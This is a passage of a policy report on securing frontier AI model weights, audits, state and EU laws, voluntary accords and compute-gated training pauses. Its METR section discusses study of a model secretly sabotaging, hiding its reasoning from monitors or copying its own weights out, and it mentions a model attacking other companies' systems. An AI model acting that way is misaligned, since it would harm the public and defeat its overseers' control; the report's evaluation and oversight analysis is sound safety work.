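Besides proposing government help, Neuberger thinks the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Even a company that knows exactly how a foreign agency might attack it loses ground to competitors if it slows down to build defences, and a requirement would deal with that problem. But a requirement without help could demand things that no private company can do, such as investigating an employee's contacts abroad with a government's powers. The two proposals therefore work best together, with the government offering vetting and threat assessments early and setting a deadline for companies to reach a certain level of security.

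Government help would also be risky. Officials who learned where a company's defences were weak would become targets for the same spies, and the reported breaches at the CIA and FBI suggest that government files might not be safe. RAND also warned that weights are much harder to protect from a company's own government. A sensible arrangement would let government testers look for ways to reach the weights without giving them a copy, and the full list of weaknesses would stay inside the company.

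## Laws and agreements that require safeguards and outside audits

By December 2026, the European Union required large AI developers by law to secure their models, and California required them to publish their security practices. New York and Illinois were due to add similar laws in January. Six US companies had also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. None of these five measures sets a security level that a developer must reach before starting a larger training run.

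| Instrument | Security it requires | When the duty applies | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Protection against non-state attackers, insiders and other attackers the company expects | Throughout the model's life, including training | The company and the European Commission, with outside evaluators for tests of the model |
| California's SB 53 | The company's own published practices for securing unreleased weights | Continuously, with a public report at release | State officials |
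| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework | From January 2027 | State officials |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California and New York | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | An independent auditor, every year |
| White House Accord | Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave | During training and deployment | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |

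### The European Code

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

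Under the Code, each company writes a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given its models' current and expected capabilities. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop roughly the first two groups. A company that expects a foreign intelligence service to want its next model should plan for that too, but each company makes its own forecast, so two companies with equally capable models could set very different goals. The Code looks stricter on insiders than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which does not cover employees with continuing access to the weights.

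The duty lasts from training until the company deletes or publishes the weights. Companies may phase in their protections as a model becomes more capable. The Code exempts any model less capable than one that people can already download.

Signatories also promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is the closest any instrument in the table comes to a compute gate, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether it has met them. A developer that passes 10^25 operations must notify the Commission but does not need its permission. Going from 10^26 to 10^27 would not trigger any new condition, because both are above that threshold.

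Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, appoint experts to test a model, fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. A withdrawal order would matter a great deal to a company with European customers, but it would do little about a model that an American company trains and uses only in the United States.

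### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering by insiders and outsiders, and how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards.

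The law sets no minimum standard for weight security or misuse safeguards. A company with weak security can comply by describing it accurately, but risks a penalty of up to $1 million if it promises strong security and falls short. That gives cautious company lawyers a reason to promise less. The law does make it harder for a company to drop a protection unnoticed, which is useful given Anthropic's changes to its own policy.

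SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If an intelligence service copied a model and quietly used it for research, the company could know about it and have no duty under this provision to tell anyone.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The short deadline could matter if a model is attacking other companies' systems, as OpenAI's did in July.

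The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits, which begin in 2028, should make it much harder for a company to publish a framework and then ignore it, but a yearly schedule can leave long gaps during training. A company could pass its audit in January, start its largest run in March, have checkpoints worth stealing by April, and not be audited again until the following January.

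California's SB 1047 would have required developers to have reasonable protections against unauthorised access, and a way to shut the model down completely, before they began training any model above 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost. Yearly outside audits would have followed. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The word "reasonable" would have left much to argue about in court, but the bill was right to require safeguards before training, and none of the state laws passed since then does so.

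### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (listed as SpaceX in later reports) on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep models from breaking into systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent committee of the board should receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

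The accord therefore covers training, which most of the state requirements do not address directly. But its controls mainly concern what a model might do, and none of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, addresses theft of the weights. An auditor could report that every control works even if an intelligence agency could easily steal the company's weights.

In early December, the companies agreed on dates with the government's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for setting the standards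 they will apply. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord also does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is checking, or agree on a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but she is right that the accord leaves this gap. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to review by other auditors.

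The whole arrangement is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. An executive order he signed in June takes the same approach, letting the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before public release if the developer agrees, as Newsday (2026) reported. The task force has one advantage for weight security because its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence. His agencies know more than any auditor about which foreign services are trying to steal from AI companies, though that knowledge isn't yet reflected in the published commitments.

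### Anthropic's framework and its leaked bill

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published in June 2026, proposes a binding law for companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026).

The framework's security requirements are broader than those in any current US law. Companies would need a security programme covering weights, training systems, partners' access and internal development. The programme would have to protect against both insiders and outsiders, and be scaled to the consequences of a breach. Companies would regularly test their defences with trial attacks, including attacks by insiders and attempts to steal research methods. They would have to report any theft of weights within 15 days, even if it hurt no one, which would close the gap in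 SB 53. The framework does not name a security level, so companies and the regulator would have to work out what "scaled to the consequences" requires.

Companies would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would see an unredacted risk report and the most capable models, ask questions about safeguards, and publish a review. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign good ones at random. The evaluator would assess the risks from the models, but companies would still mostly check their own weight security, which is the hardest protection to judge from outside. They would run the trial attacks on it themselves, and government testers would join only in later trials.

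Quartz described the framework as a call for legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments. If a company skipped its evaluation, or if the evaluation found that its models as deployed posed a significant risk of catastrophe, the government could fine it, bar it from deploying more models or restrict those already in use. None of these penalties would stop training, so a company barred from deploying new models could still train a larger one and store it on the same poorly protected servers.

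In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The June framework had offered both licensing and court approval as options. The bill omitted the first and adopted the second, which was the lighter choice in each case. The court test would suit weight security especially badly, because the government could show that a company's defences were weak but would struggle to show that a theft and a resulting catastrophe were imminent.

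The bill would also have overridden some state laws. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should do this only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. In response to criticism from safety advocates, the company said that the bill's wording on state law was not precise enough and that it would rewrite that wording.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, includes a hazard scale and resident examiners. Resident examiners would be present between yearly audits, when visiting auditors are not. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps inspectors at each nuclear power plant. An examiner working at OpenAI could have asked in June why staff had let a suspicious test continue, months before a visiting auditor would have found the alert in a log. The examiner could also check whether new security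 was working before a training run began. Examiners who spend years at one company may come to see problems as the company does, so a regulator would need to rotate them.

### What an audit of readiness examines

If a company says that nobody can open the weights without a second person's approval, an auditor can check this in several ways, each of which catches failures that the others miss.

The auditor first reads the written rule, diagrams of the systems that hold the weights, lists of everyone with access, past incident reports and approved exceptions. This shows whether the rule would work if everyone followed it, and would reveal an obvious gap, such as a backup server that the rule doesn't mention.

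The auditor then tests the control by trying, without approval, to open a harmless file under the same protection, and by checking a sample of past sessions in the access log. If staff got around the rule in 2 percent of sessions, a random sample of 50 would have about a 64 percent chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 150 would have about a 95 percent chance, though it could still miss a rare exception.

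In a simulated attack, testers ignore the rule and look for any way to reach the weights. They might trick an engineer into installing a program, or enter through a supplier. Simulated attacks provide the best evidence about how separate controls work together, but their value depends on the testers' skill and time.

Interviews help an auditor find what nobody wrote down. An engineer on the night shift, for example, knows what happens when the second approver is asleep. The auditor should choose whom to interview and speak to them without a manager present. The auditor should also have access to live systems, because the company selects which screenshots to share. Reading the policies, even if they were correct, would not have revealed that classifiers were missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms.

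Audits of misuse safeguards work the same way, but test for jailbreaks instead of break-ins. Under a compute gate, the auditor would also have to assess the next model's data centre and its staff before the valuable weights were stored there. Desai notes that a new service for auditing AI agents includes retesting every three months. A large training run can last about that long, so the auditor would probably need to return at least once before it ended.

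### When Anthropic's policy requires an outside review

Anthropic's policy has some of the most detailed rules for outside review of a developer's safety case, and they apply to its Risk Reports. Anthropic must obtain a review only if a report covers a model that has reached its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. A report on a model that could help create new biological weapons would not require a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review in other cases.

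The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic should not choose a team whose revenue depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, and the Trust must approve the choice. The reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They may publish criticism freely as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

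These rules protect independence well and are stricter than anything in the accord. They are less suited to weight security because they require expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, not in counterintelligence. Anthropic can split a report among several specialists, so it could assign the security section to experts in theft by states, but the policy does not require it to.

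The review also comes after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report and any development plans that follow from it. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board, and asks for comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers a report, and may require this later. Under a compute gate, the review would also have to come before the executives' decision.

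### What METR could and could not establish

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows what an outside review can achieve. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4 would secretly act in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR read Anthropic's full report, a draft of an internal review, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 had not reached a higher capability threshold.

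METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its judgement would depend on, then followed up in writing and in interviews with key employees. It asked how the company had checked the accuracy of its monitoring, whether training might have taught the model to hide its reasoning, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Interviews make a false answer riskier for a company, since several people would have to tell the same story. But the evidence METR lists comes from Anthropic's publications, what Anthropic shared with it, and METR's own earlier measurements of how well the models handle software tasks. It does not include an attempt to get around Anthropic's controls.

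METR's review led Anthropic to fix some issues in the report. Partly because of these fixes, the published review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier version. METR still thought that Anthropic was too confident about its ability to notice bad intentions in a model, because a model might act on simple bad intentions without writing down any reasoning. Overall, METR agreed that the risk was very low.

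Anthropic had marked each redaction in the public text, and METR confirmed that the marks were accurate and the reasons fair on balance. Most of the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions. The exceptions were an estimate of how much more effective compute Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model, and details of how Opus 4 differed from its successor, Opus 4.1. METR relied on both to judge how capable the models were. Readers can learn that the estimate exists and that METR found it convincing, but they can't check the reasoning. This is awkward for a compute gate, which the amount of compute would trigger. An auditor would have to be free to say publicly whether a run exceeded the threshold, even if the exact figure stayed secret.

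The report's scope limited its finding more than the redactions did. Anthropic (2025) covered only harm caused largely by the model's own actions, and left out cases in which people's deliberate actions play a central role. It therefore considered whether Opus 4 might copy its own weights out of the company, but not whether a spy might take them. Anthropic's reassurance also rested partly on the model's poor reliability at long, complex tasks. That was a good reason not to worry about Opus 4, but it doesn't show that the company's protections would be enough for a better model.

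The review could not have delayed the release of Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic released the model in May 2025 and METR published its findings on 28 October. By then Anthropic had also released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report did not cover. The delay did not break any commitment, since Anthropic called the exercise a pilot and its policy did not require the report.

METR has also reviewed later reports. In March, METR (2026) examined an unredacted report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered part of the February Risk Report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. When METR (2026) published its findings on that section in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in the ways the updated review had anticipated. Outside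 reviewers can evidently get deep access and influence what a company publishes, but none of these reviews audited whether a thief could reach the weights.

### Keeping the findings away from thieves

A thorough audit of weight security produces a list of a company's weak points, with proof that each can be exploited. That list would be very useful to an intelligence service. But if the auditor publishes only the word "satisfactory", outsiders have little more to rely on than the company's own assurance.

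The usual way to publish a report containing sensitive information is to write a full version and a redacted one, and have an independent reviewer compare them. In its 2025 review, METR judged each redaction by its scope, the reason given, the balance between secrecy and the public interest, and whether it affected any disagreement with the report. This works well for an argument about a model's behaviour, where most of the text can be public, but it would work less well for security. Anthropic already redacts caveats about its weight controls from its Risk Report, and most of a full security audit would probably have to be redacted.

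Anthropic's June framework proposes giving the government more detail than the public gets. After a trial attack, a company would tell the regulator which categories of weakness the testers found and how far it had got with repairs. The regulator could also ask for detailed documentation of the security programme. It might learn, for example, that testers had found two serious flaws in the handling of suppliers' software and that the company had fixed one. That information would be of little help to a thief, but it would be enough for the regulator to ask why the other flaw was still open. The regulator would still depend on the company to say which flaws were serious, unless its own staff could read the full findings on the company's premises.

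Auditors would also be attractive targets for hackers. The framework would require evaluators with sensitive access to protect it in proportion to the damage a breach could do, and would forbid them to copy or keep confidential information. But an auditor that keeps no records can't later show how it reached its conclusion. The independent quality review that Desai wants depends on such records, and US rules require auditors of public companies to keep theirs for seven years. An AI company could store the auditor's files on its own isolated network, sealed so that the company could not alter them, and a second auditor could read them there.

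The public part of an audit report could include the class of attacker the auditor assessed, the systems it examined and those it left out, when the tests took place, how long the testers had, whether they reached the weights, and whether any serious finding remained unresolved. None of this requires describing a weakness. Anthropic's confidentiality rules would let a reviewer publish most of it, but a model's size is secret under those rules. An auditor checking a limit on outgoing data could therefore report how many weeks a theft would take instead of how large the file is.

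## Security and safeguard conditions in proposals for slowing or restarting AI training

Several 2026 proposals for slowing AI training cite poor security as a reason, but they rarely require a company to improve security before training a more capable model. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, published one of the most detailed proposals. It was responding to an open letter in which over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development.

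The group offers four options. The government could temporarily forbid companies to improve their best models, for instance by making them spend all their computing power on serving customers. A milder rule would reserve perhaps 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which the companies would have to publish. A third option would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The most ambitious option is a limit on existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. Outside assessors would estimate the risk each company was creating, and the limit might be 1 percent per month.

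None of these options makes secure weights a condition for further training. The temporary ban would end once the government was ready to enforce another option, even if the weights were no harder to steal than before. The nine-month rule could put a thief ahead of the developer, who would have to wait nine months before using its new model for AI research, while anyone who stole a copy could start at once.

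Assessors could count theft towards the limit on existential risk, but the AI Futures Project thinks competitors' gains from stolen models would be hard to capture in short-term assessments. A company with poor security could also stay well within the limit. If it had a 10 percent chance of having its weights stolen each year, and one such theft in ten led to an existential catastrophe, theft would add slightly less than 0.1 percent per month, under a tenth of the limit.

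The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down could help with security. US companies are far from able to keep out state hackers, so China might obtain superhuman AI soon after they build it. If the companies slowed down while rapidly improving their security, the US might end up with a larger lead. That is plausible, but none of the four options would make companies spend the extra time on security.

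### Pauses and treaties

In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, argued in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that leading developers and governments should have a way to slow or pause AI development together. According to Quartz, they want well-resourced labs in several countries to agree on conditions for stopping, and for each lab to be able to check that the others have complied. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* notes that nobody has yet agreed what would trigger or end such a pause, or who would oversee it.

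Neither account mentions weight security or misuse safeguards as a condition for restarting. Yet a company that had stopped all training could still steal a rival's model and run it. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so inspectors looking for large training runs could easily miss the stolen model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called in September for slower progress so that risk prevention could keep up. In November he proposed five principles for legislation, which *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement by AI, and pacing the frontier. Weight security is not one of the five, although an audit could cover it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails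 in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had also delayed training.

Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed because China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the US could without losing to China. If China stole model weights, the US would have to speed up, so his plan needs good security even though he does not include it in this restart rule.

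Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an international agreement for a coalition led by the US and China. It would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research until development could proceed without catastrophic risks, including misuse by malicious actors. This aim is broader than preventing the theft of model weights. Before restarting training, the members of any agreement with such an aim would need to know what evidence would show that they had achieved it.

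OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something closer to a compute gate. As described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), companies would adopt common limits based partly on how well their models predict text. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a certain milestone. A similar gate could require a weight-security milestone instead.

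### The argument for waiting until states cannot steal the weights

In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in December, Harjas (2026) argues that it makes no sense for America to let its AI companies push the frontier until they are secure against states. American companies often justify rapid development by saying that the US must stay ahead of China. Harjas replies that a lead is worth little if China can steal it.

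In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) is most worried about a superhuman automated researcher. He also explains why a lead might matter for safety. If the world failed to agree on a pause, careful companies could "burn the lead", meaning they would use the time before a careless rival caught up to work on making their most advanced AI safe. A six-month lead would give them up to six months, but they would have almost no time if the rival stole the model on the first day.

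Situational Awareness' *lock down the labs* made a similar argument earlier, saying that the theft of GPT-4's weights mattered little compared with securing the far more powerful AI to come. Both essays are right to match security to the future model. But Harjas's evidence is weaker, because he cites a security startup that took over two OpenAI employee accounts, which is much easier than copying the weights of an unreleased model.

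The argument also assumes that waiting would preserve the lead, but the lead might shrink because China can keep working while American companies build their defences. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how likely theft is, how much a thief would gain, and how long the defences would take to build.

### What a thief gains over a free download

A stolen model's value falls once anyone can download an equally good one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long this takes by comparing scores on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

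Other measures give longer gaps. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of about 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months in hacking. A general index can therefore understate how much a thief would gain in the ability they want.

Someone who steals a model on the day of its public release might be three months ahead of people who wait for a free one in general ability, and six to seven months ahead in hacking. That isn't a strong reason to delay training for years. But these gaps are measured from public release, and as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Someone who steals a model two months before its release would be about five months ahead in general ability and eight or nine in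 hacking.

Stealing a model that speeds up AI research would give the thief an advantage that lasts even after an equally good model is free to download. Suppose the stolen model doubles the thief's rate of progress for the five months before that happens. The thief makes ten months' progress in that time. Everyone else can then work at the same speed, but the thief keeps the extra five months of progress.

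The gap can also change. If a slowdown held back the leading American companies while others kept publishing weights, the gap would probably shrink, making a theft less valuable. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the freely available models would fall further behind. A regulator would need to estimate the gap again for each gate, using the abilities that matter to the likely thief.

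### One gate worked through

In the first section's example, a developer used 10^26 operations to train its last model and wants to use 10^27 for the next. Suppose it now has to meet security and safeguard conditions before it can start. The figures in the table are assumptions, except the open-weight gaps used to estimate the thief's lead.

| Question | Assumptions | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What will the model be able to do? | Training methods are three times as efficient as at the last run, so the new run is equivalent to 30 times the old one | Probably find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems, with a one-in-ten chance of dramatically speeding up AI research |
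| Who is most likely to steal it? | Several foreign intelligence agencies want a better hacking model | A state, through a standard operation |
| How far ahead would a stolen copy put them? | The developer releases the model two months after training ends | About five months in general ability and eight or nine in hacking |
| What security does it need? | The thief has the resources in RAND's fourth class | SL4 |
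| How long will that take? | The developer is at SL3 and has been working towards SL4 for a year | Six more months |
| Can the run start? | An auditor confirms the developer's estimate | Not for six months |

The forecast of what the model will be able to do is the weakest part. Anthropic notes that METR found Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. If assessors can't tell how capable the current model is, their forecast for the next one could be badly wrong.

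The one-in-ten chance that the model will speed up AI research is a reason to consider SL5, since a state might make stealing such a model a top priority. Requiring SL5 in advance would delay the run by years because of the buildings and chips it requires. The regulator could instead require SL4 and order regular tests of checkpoints during training. If a checkpoint turned out to be much better at AI research than expected, the developer would stop training and move the weights offline. The weights would have weaker protection until each test, so the tests would have to be frequent.

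Suppose the chance of theft is 10 percent per year at SL3 and 2 percent at SL4. Suppose also that this step lasts two years, until the next tenfold increase, and that the developer keeps improving the model, so there is always something worth stealing. If the risk in each year is independent, the chance of at least one theft over the two years is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, at SL3 and 1 − 0.98², or about 4 percent, at SL4. The six-month wait therefore reduces the chance of theft by about 15 percentage points.

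Suppose the US leads China by six months, the middle of the AI Futures Project's estimated range. The group thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American methods. If the lead shrinks steadily over that year, a six-month delay would halve it to three months.

If the run starts now, the US has an 81 percent chance of keeping its six-month lead and a 19 percent chance of losing all of it to theft, for an average lead of 4.9 months. If the US waits, it has a 96 percent chance of keeping a three-month lead, for an average of 2.9 months. On these assumptions, a government that cared only about its lead should let the run start now. Waiting would be better for the lead only if the yearly chance of theft at SL3 were above about 31 percent.

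Harjas's conclusion therefore follows if he is right that a state could steal the model easily, but not if theft is merely a serious possibility. A developer less than about two months from reaching SL4 would also preserve more of its lead by waiting than by starting at once, even with a 10 percent yearly risk of theft.

A government would want to protect more than its lead, because thieves could use the model to attack hospitals or power companies, or pass it on to people who would. In this example, waiting shortens the average lead by two months and lowers the risk of theft by 15 percentage points. Waiting is the right decision if the government would give up more than about 13 months of lead to prevent one such theft. Some governments might do so for a model that can break into well-defended systems without help, but hardly any would for an ordinary coding model.

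The theft risks are guesses, and an auditor can't measure them. RAND's ratings cover single techniques used against an average technology company, and no one has data on thefts from companies at SL4. If SL4 reduced the yearly risk only to 6 percent, the two-year risk would be about 12 percent and the wait would achieve only half as much. The calculation is still useful because people who disagree about the gate can use it to identify which number they dispute.

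### Training compute as a poor guide to a model's value

The example assumed that a tenfold increase in compute would produce a much more valuable model, but that assumption has become less reliable. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, so a gate at that level would not have applied to them.

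*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold per year. At that rate, a developer that stayed below the gate could get the equivalent of a tenfold larger run in about 15 months without using more compute. At the slower rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, it would take about 27 months. In either case, the developer could still end up with the dangerous model before it had finished building its defences.

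A regulator could lower the gate each year to compensate. If methods became three times as efficient per year, a gate set at 10^27 would have to fall to about 3 × 10^26 after one year and 10^26 after two. At a sixfold rate, it would have to fall below 3 × 10^25 in two years. The gate would then start to apply to many companies that lacked the best methods and whose models were therefore nowhere near the frontier.

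On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called Kaplan's figures bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller clusters outside the agreement might soon be enough. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan had written about most Claude models, not all, and that the strongest may have used more compute. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods could produce an equally good model with a third of that. By his estimate, the run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 might use about 1.5 × 10^27. If he is right, compute still separates the largest projects from the rest, but will do so for less time than the treaties' designers expected.

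Limits on compute may still slow progress more than these figures suggest. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model in which investment in compute also leads to better algorithms. Researchers need chips to test ideas, so with fewer chips they would find fewer improvements. But this effect depends on a company's total compute, and a gate limits only the size of a single run. A company that had to wait could use its idle chips for thousands of small experiments and discover better methods sooner. The AI Futures Project's rule on serving customers would prevent this by limiting how much compute a company could use for research.

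Pretraining loss, which Pachocki suggested as one basis for his limits, measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. It would capture some progress that compute misses, because better algorithms lower the loss even if compute stays the same. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, it does not reflect the later reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they can hack.

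A regulator could still use loss to supplement a compute threshold. Before a run starts, planned compute is the only measurement available, so the regulator could use it to decide which runs to examine. Once training began, it could order the developer to stop if the loss fell much further than forecast. Tests of hacking and research ability would still have to cover the reinforcement learning stage. A developer might also plan a run just below the threshold and rely on better methods to make up the difference, so the regulator would need to ask about methods as well as compute.

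If algorithms matter more than compute, a rival with enough chips has more reason to steal algorithms, and a condition for training larger models that required securing only the weights would leave those algorithms unprotected.

### Rivals under a common regime

Anthropic recommends that leading developers defend their most capable models against the strongest plausible thieves outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside the regime would not have to defend their weights against one another. In the worked example, if every state able to mount a serious operation joined, the required security level might fall from SL4 to SL3. The developer already has SL3, so the training run could then start immediately.

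The exception makes some sense. Members that advance at the same pace would have similar models, so they would gain little by stealing from one another, and a credible regime would punish any member it caught. Requiring every company to defend against every other would make them all spend heavily to prevent attacks that the regime already deters.

Deterrence against stealing model weights works best between companies in the same country. If OpenAI stole Anthropic's weights, Anthropic could sue, prosecutors could bring charges, and any employee involved could report it. OpenAI would also find it hard to earn money from the model without revealing the theft.

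These deterrents are much weaker against a state that decides to leave the regime. Such a state would have strong reason to steal weights first, while the other members still trusted it to comply. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that a major member defects, the chance over two years is almost 10 percent. In the example, a developer needed 18 months to get from SL3 to SL4, but the defector could start stealing months before anyone knew it was leaving.

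The regime could make such a theft more valuable. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave a lot of compute not being used to improve AI, which could lead to very rapid progress if the agreement collapsed. A defector with idle chips and a stolen model could use both at once. Members may also let one another's inspectors into their data centres, and an intelligence agency could recruit some of those inspectors.

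Anthropic limits the exception to credible regimes, but to be credible on weight security, a regime would have to be able to detect theft. Inspectors can look for large data centres and measure their power use. Copying a file leaves much less evidence, and a member could keep stolen weights unused until it defected.

A better version of the exception would depend on how quickly a developer could restore each protection. Members could relax limits on staff travel or give one another's researchers more access to a model through a narrow interface, since they could reverse both within days. They should keep the isolated networks, secure chips and shielded buildings, because nobody could rebuild those in time. The developer in the example would still have to wait for the parts of SL4 that take a long time to build.

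### Whether to require misuse safeguards before training

The example gate so far covers only weight security. It could also require safeguards against misuse before training starts, but engineers would then have to prepare them for a model that does not exist yet.

Opponents of requiring misuse safeguards before training can point out that a developer can prevent most misuse by not giving anyone access to the model. It can finish training, store the model securely and then build the classifiers before release. If the model turns out to be harmless, the developer has not delayed training for safeguards it didn't need. Weight security is needed during training, because the first useful checkpoint is already worth stealing.

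They can also argue that nobody knows what to guard against. A list of safeguards written before Anthropic trained its Mythos-class models would probably have left out the virus-related skill that later led the company to block nearly all biology requests. Anthropic says it has found lists of specific controls too rigid for future models, and now prefers to describe which attackers a developer must be able to stop. A developer could pass a test of its safeguards on an old model and still be unprepared for the new one.

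Supporters can reply that much of the work doesn't depend on the new model. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers came from a software setting, and Anthropic could have found it at any time. Employees also start using new models long before release, some of them during training. If a developer leaves all the work until training ends, its staff must either wait or use the model without safeguards, and they will be under pressure not to wait.

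The timing also affects how firmly a regulator can act. Before training, a delay leaves some of the developer's chips idle and postpones the start. Once the developer has spent perhaps a billion dollars on a finished model, it loses sales with every month of delay, and its customers and investors will want the model too, so it will push much harder for a lenient reading of the rules. This is a good argument for settling the standard before training, though it doesn't mean the developer must meet the whole standard by then.

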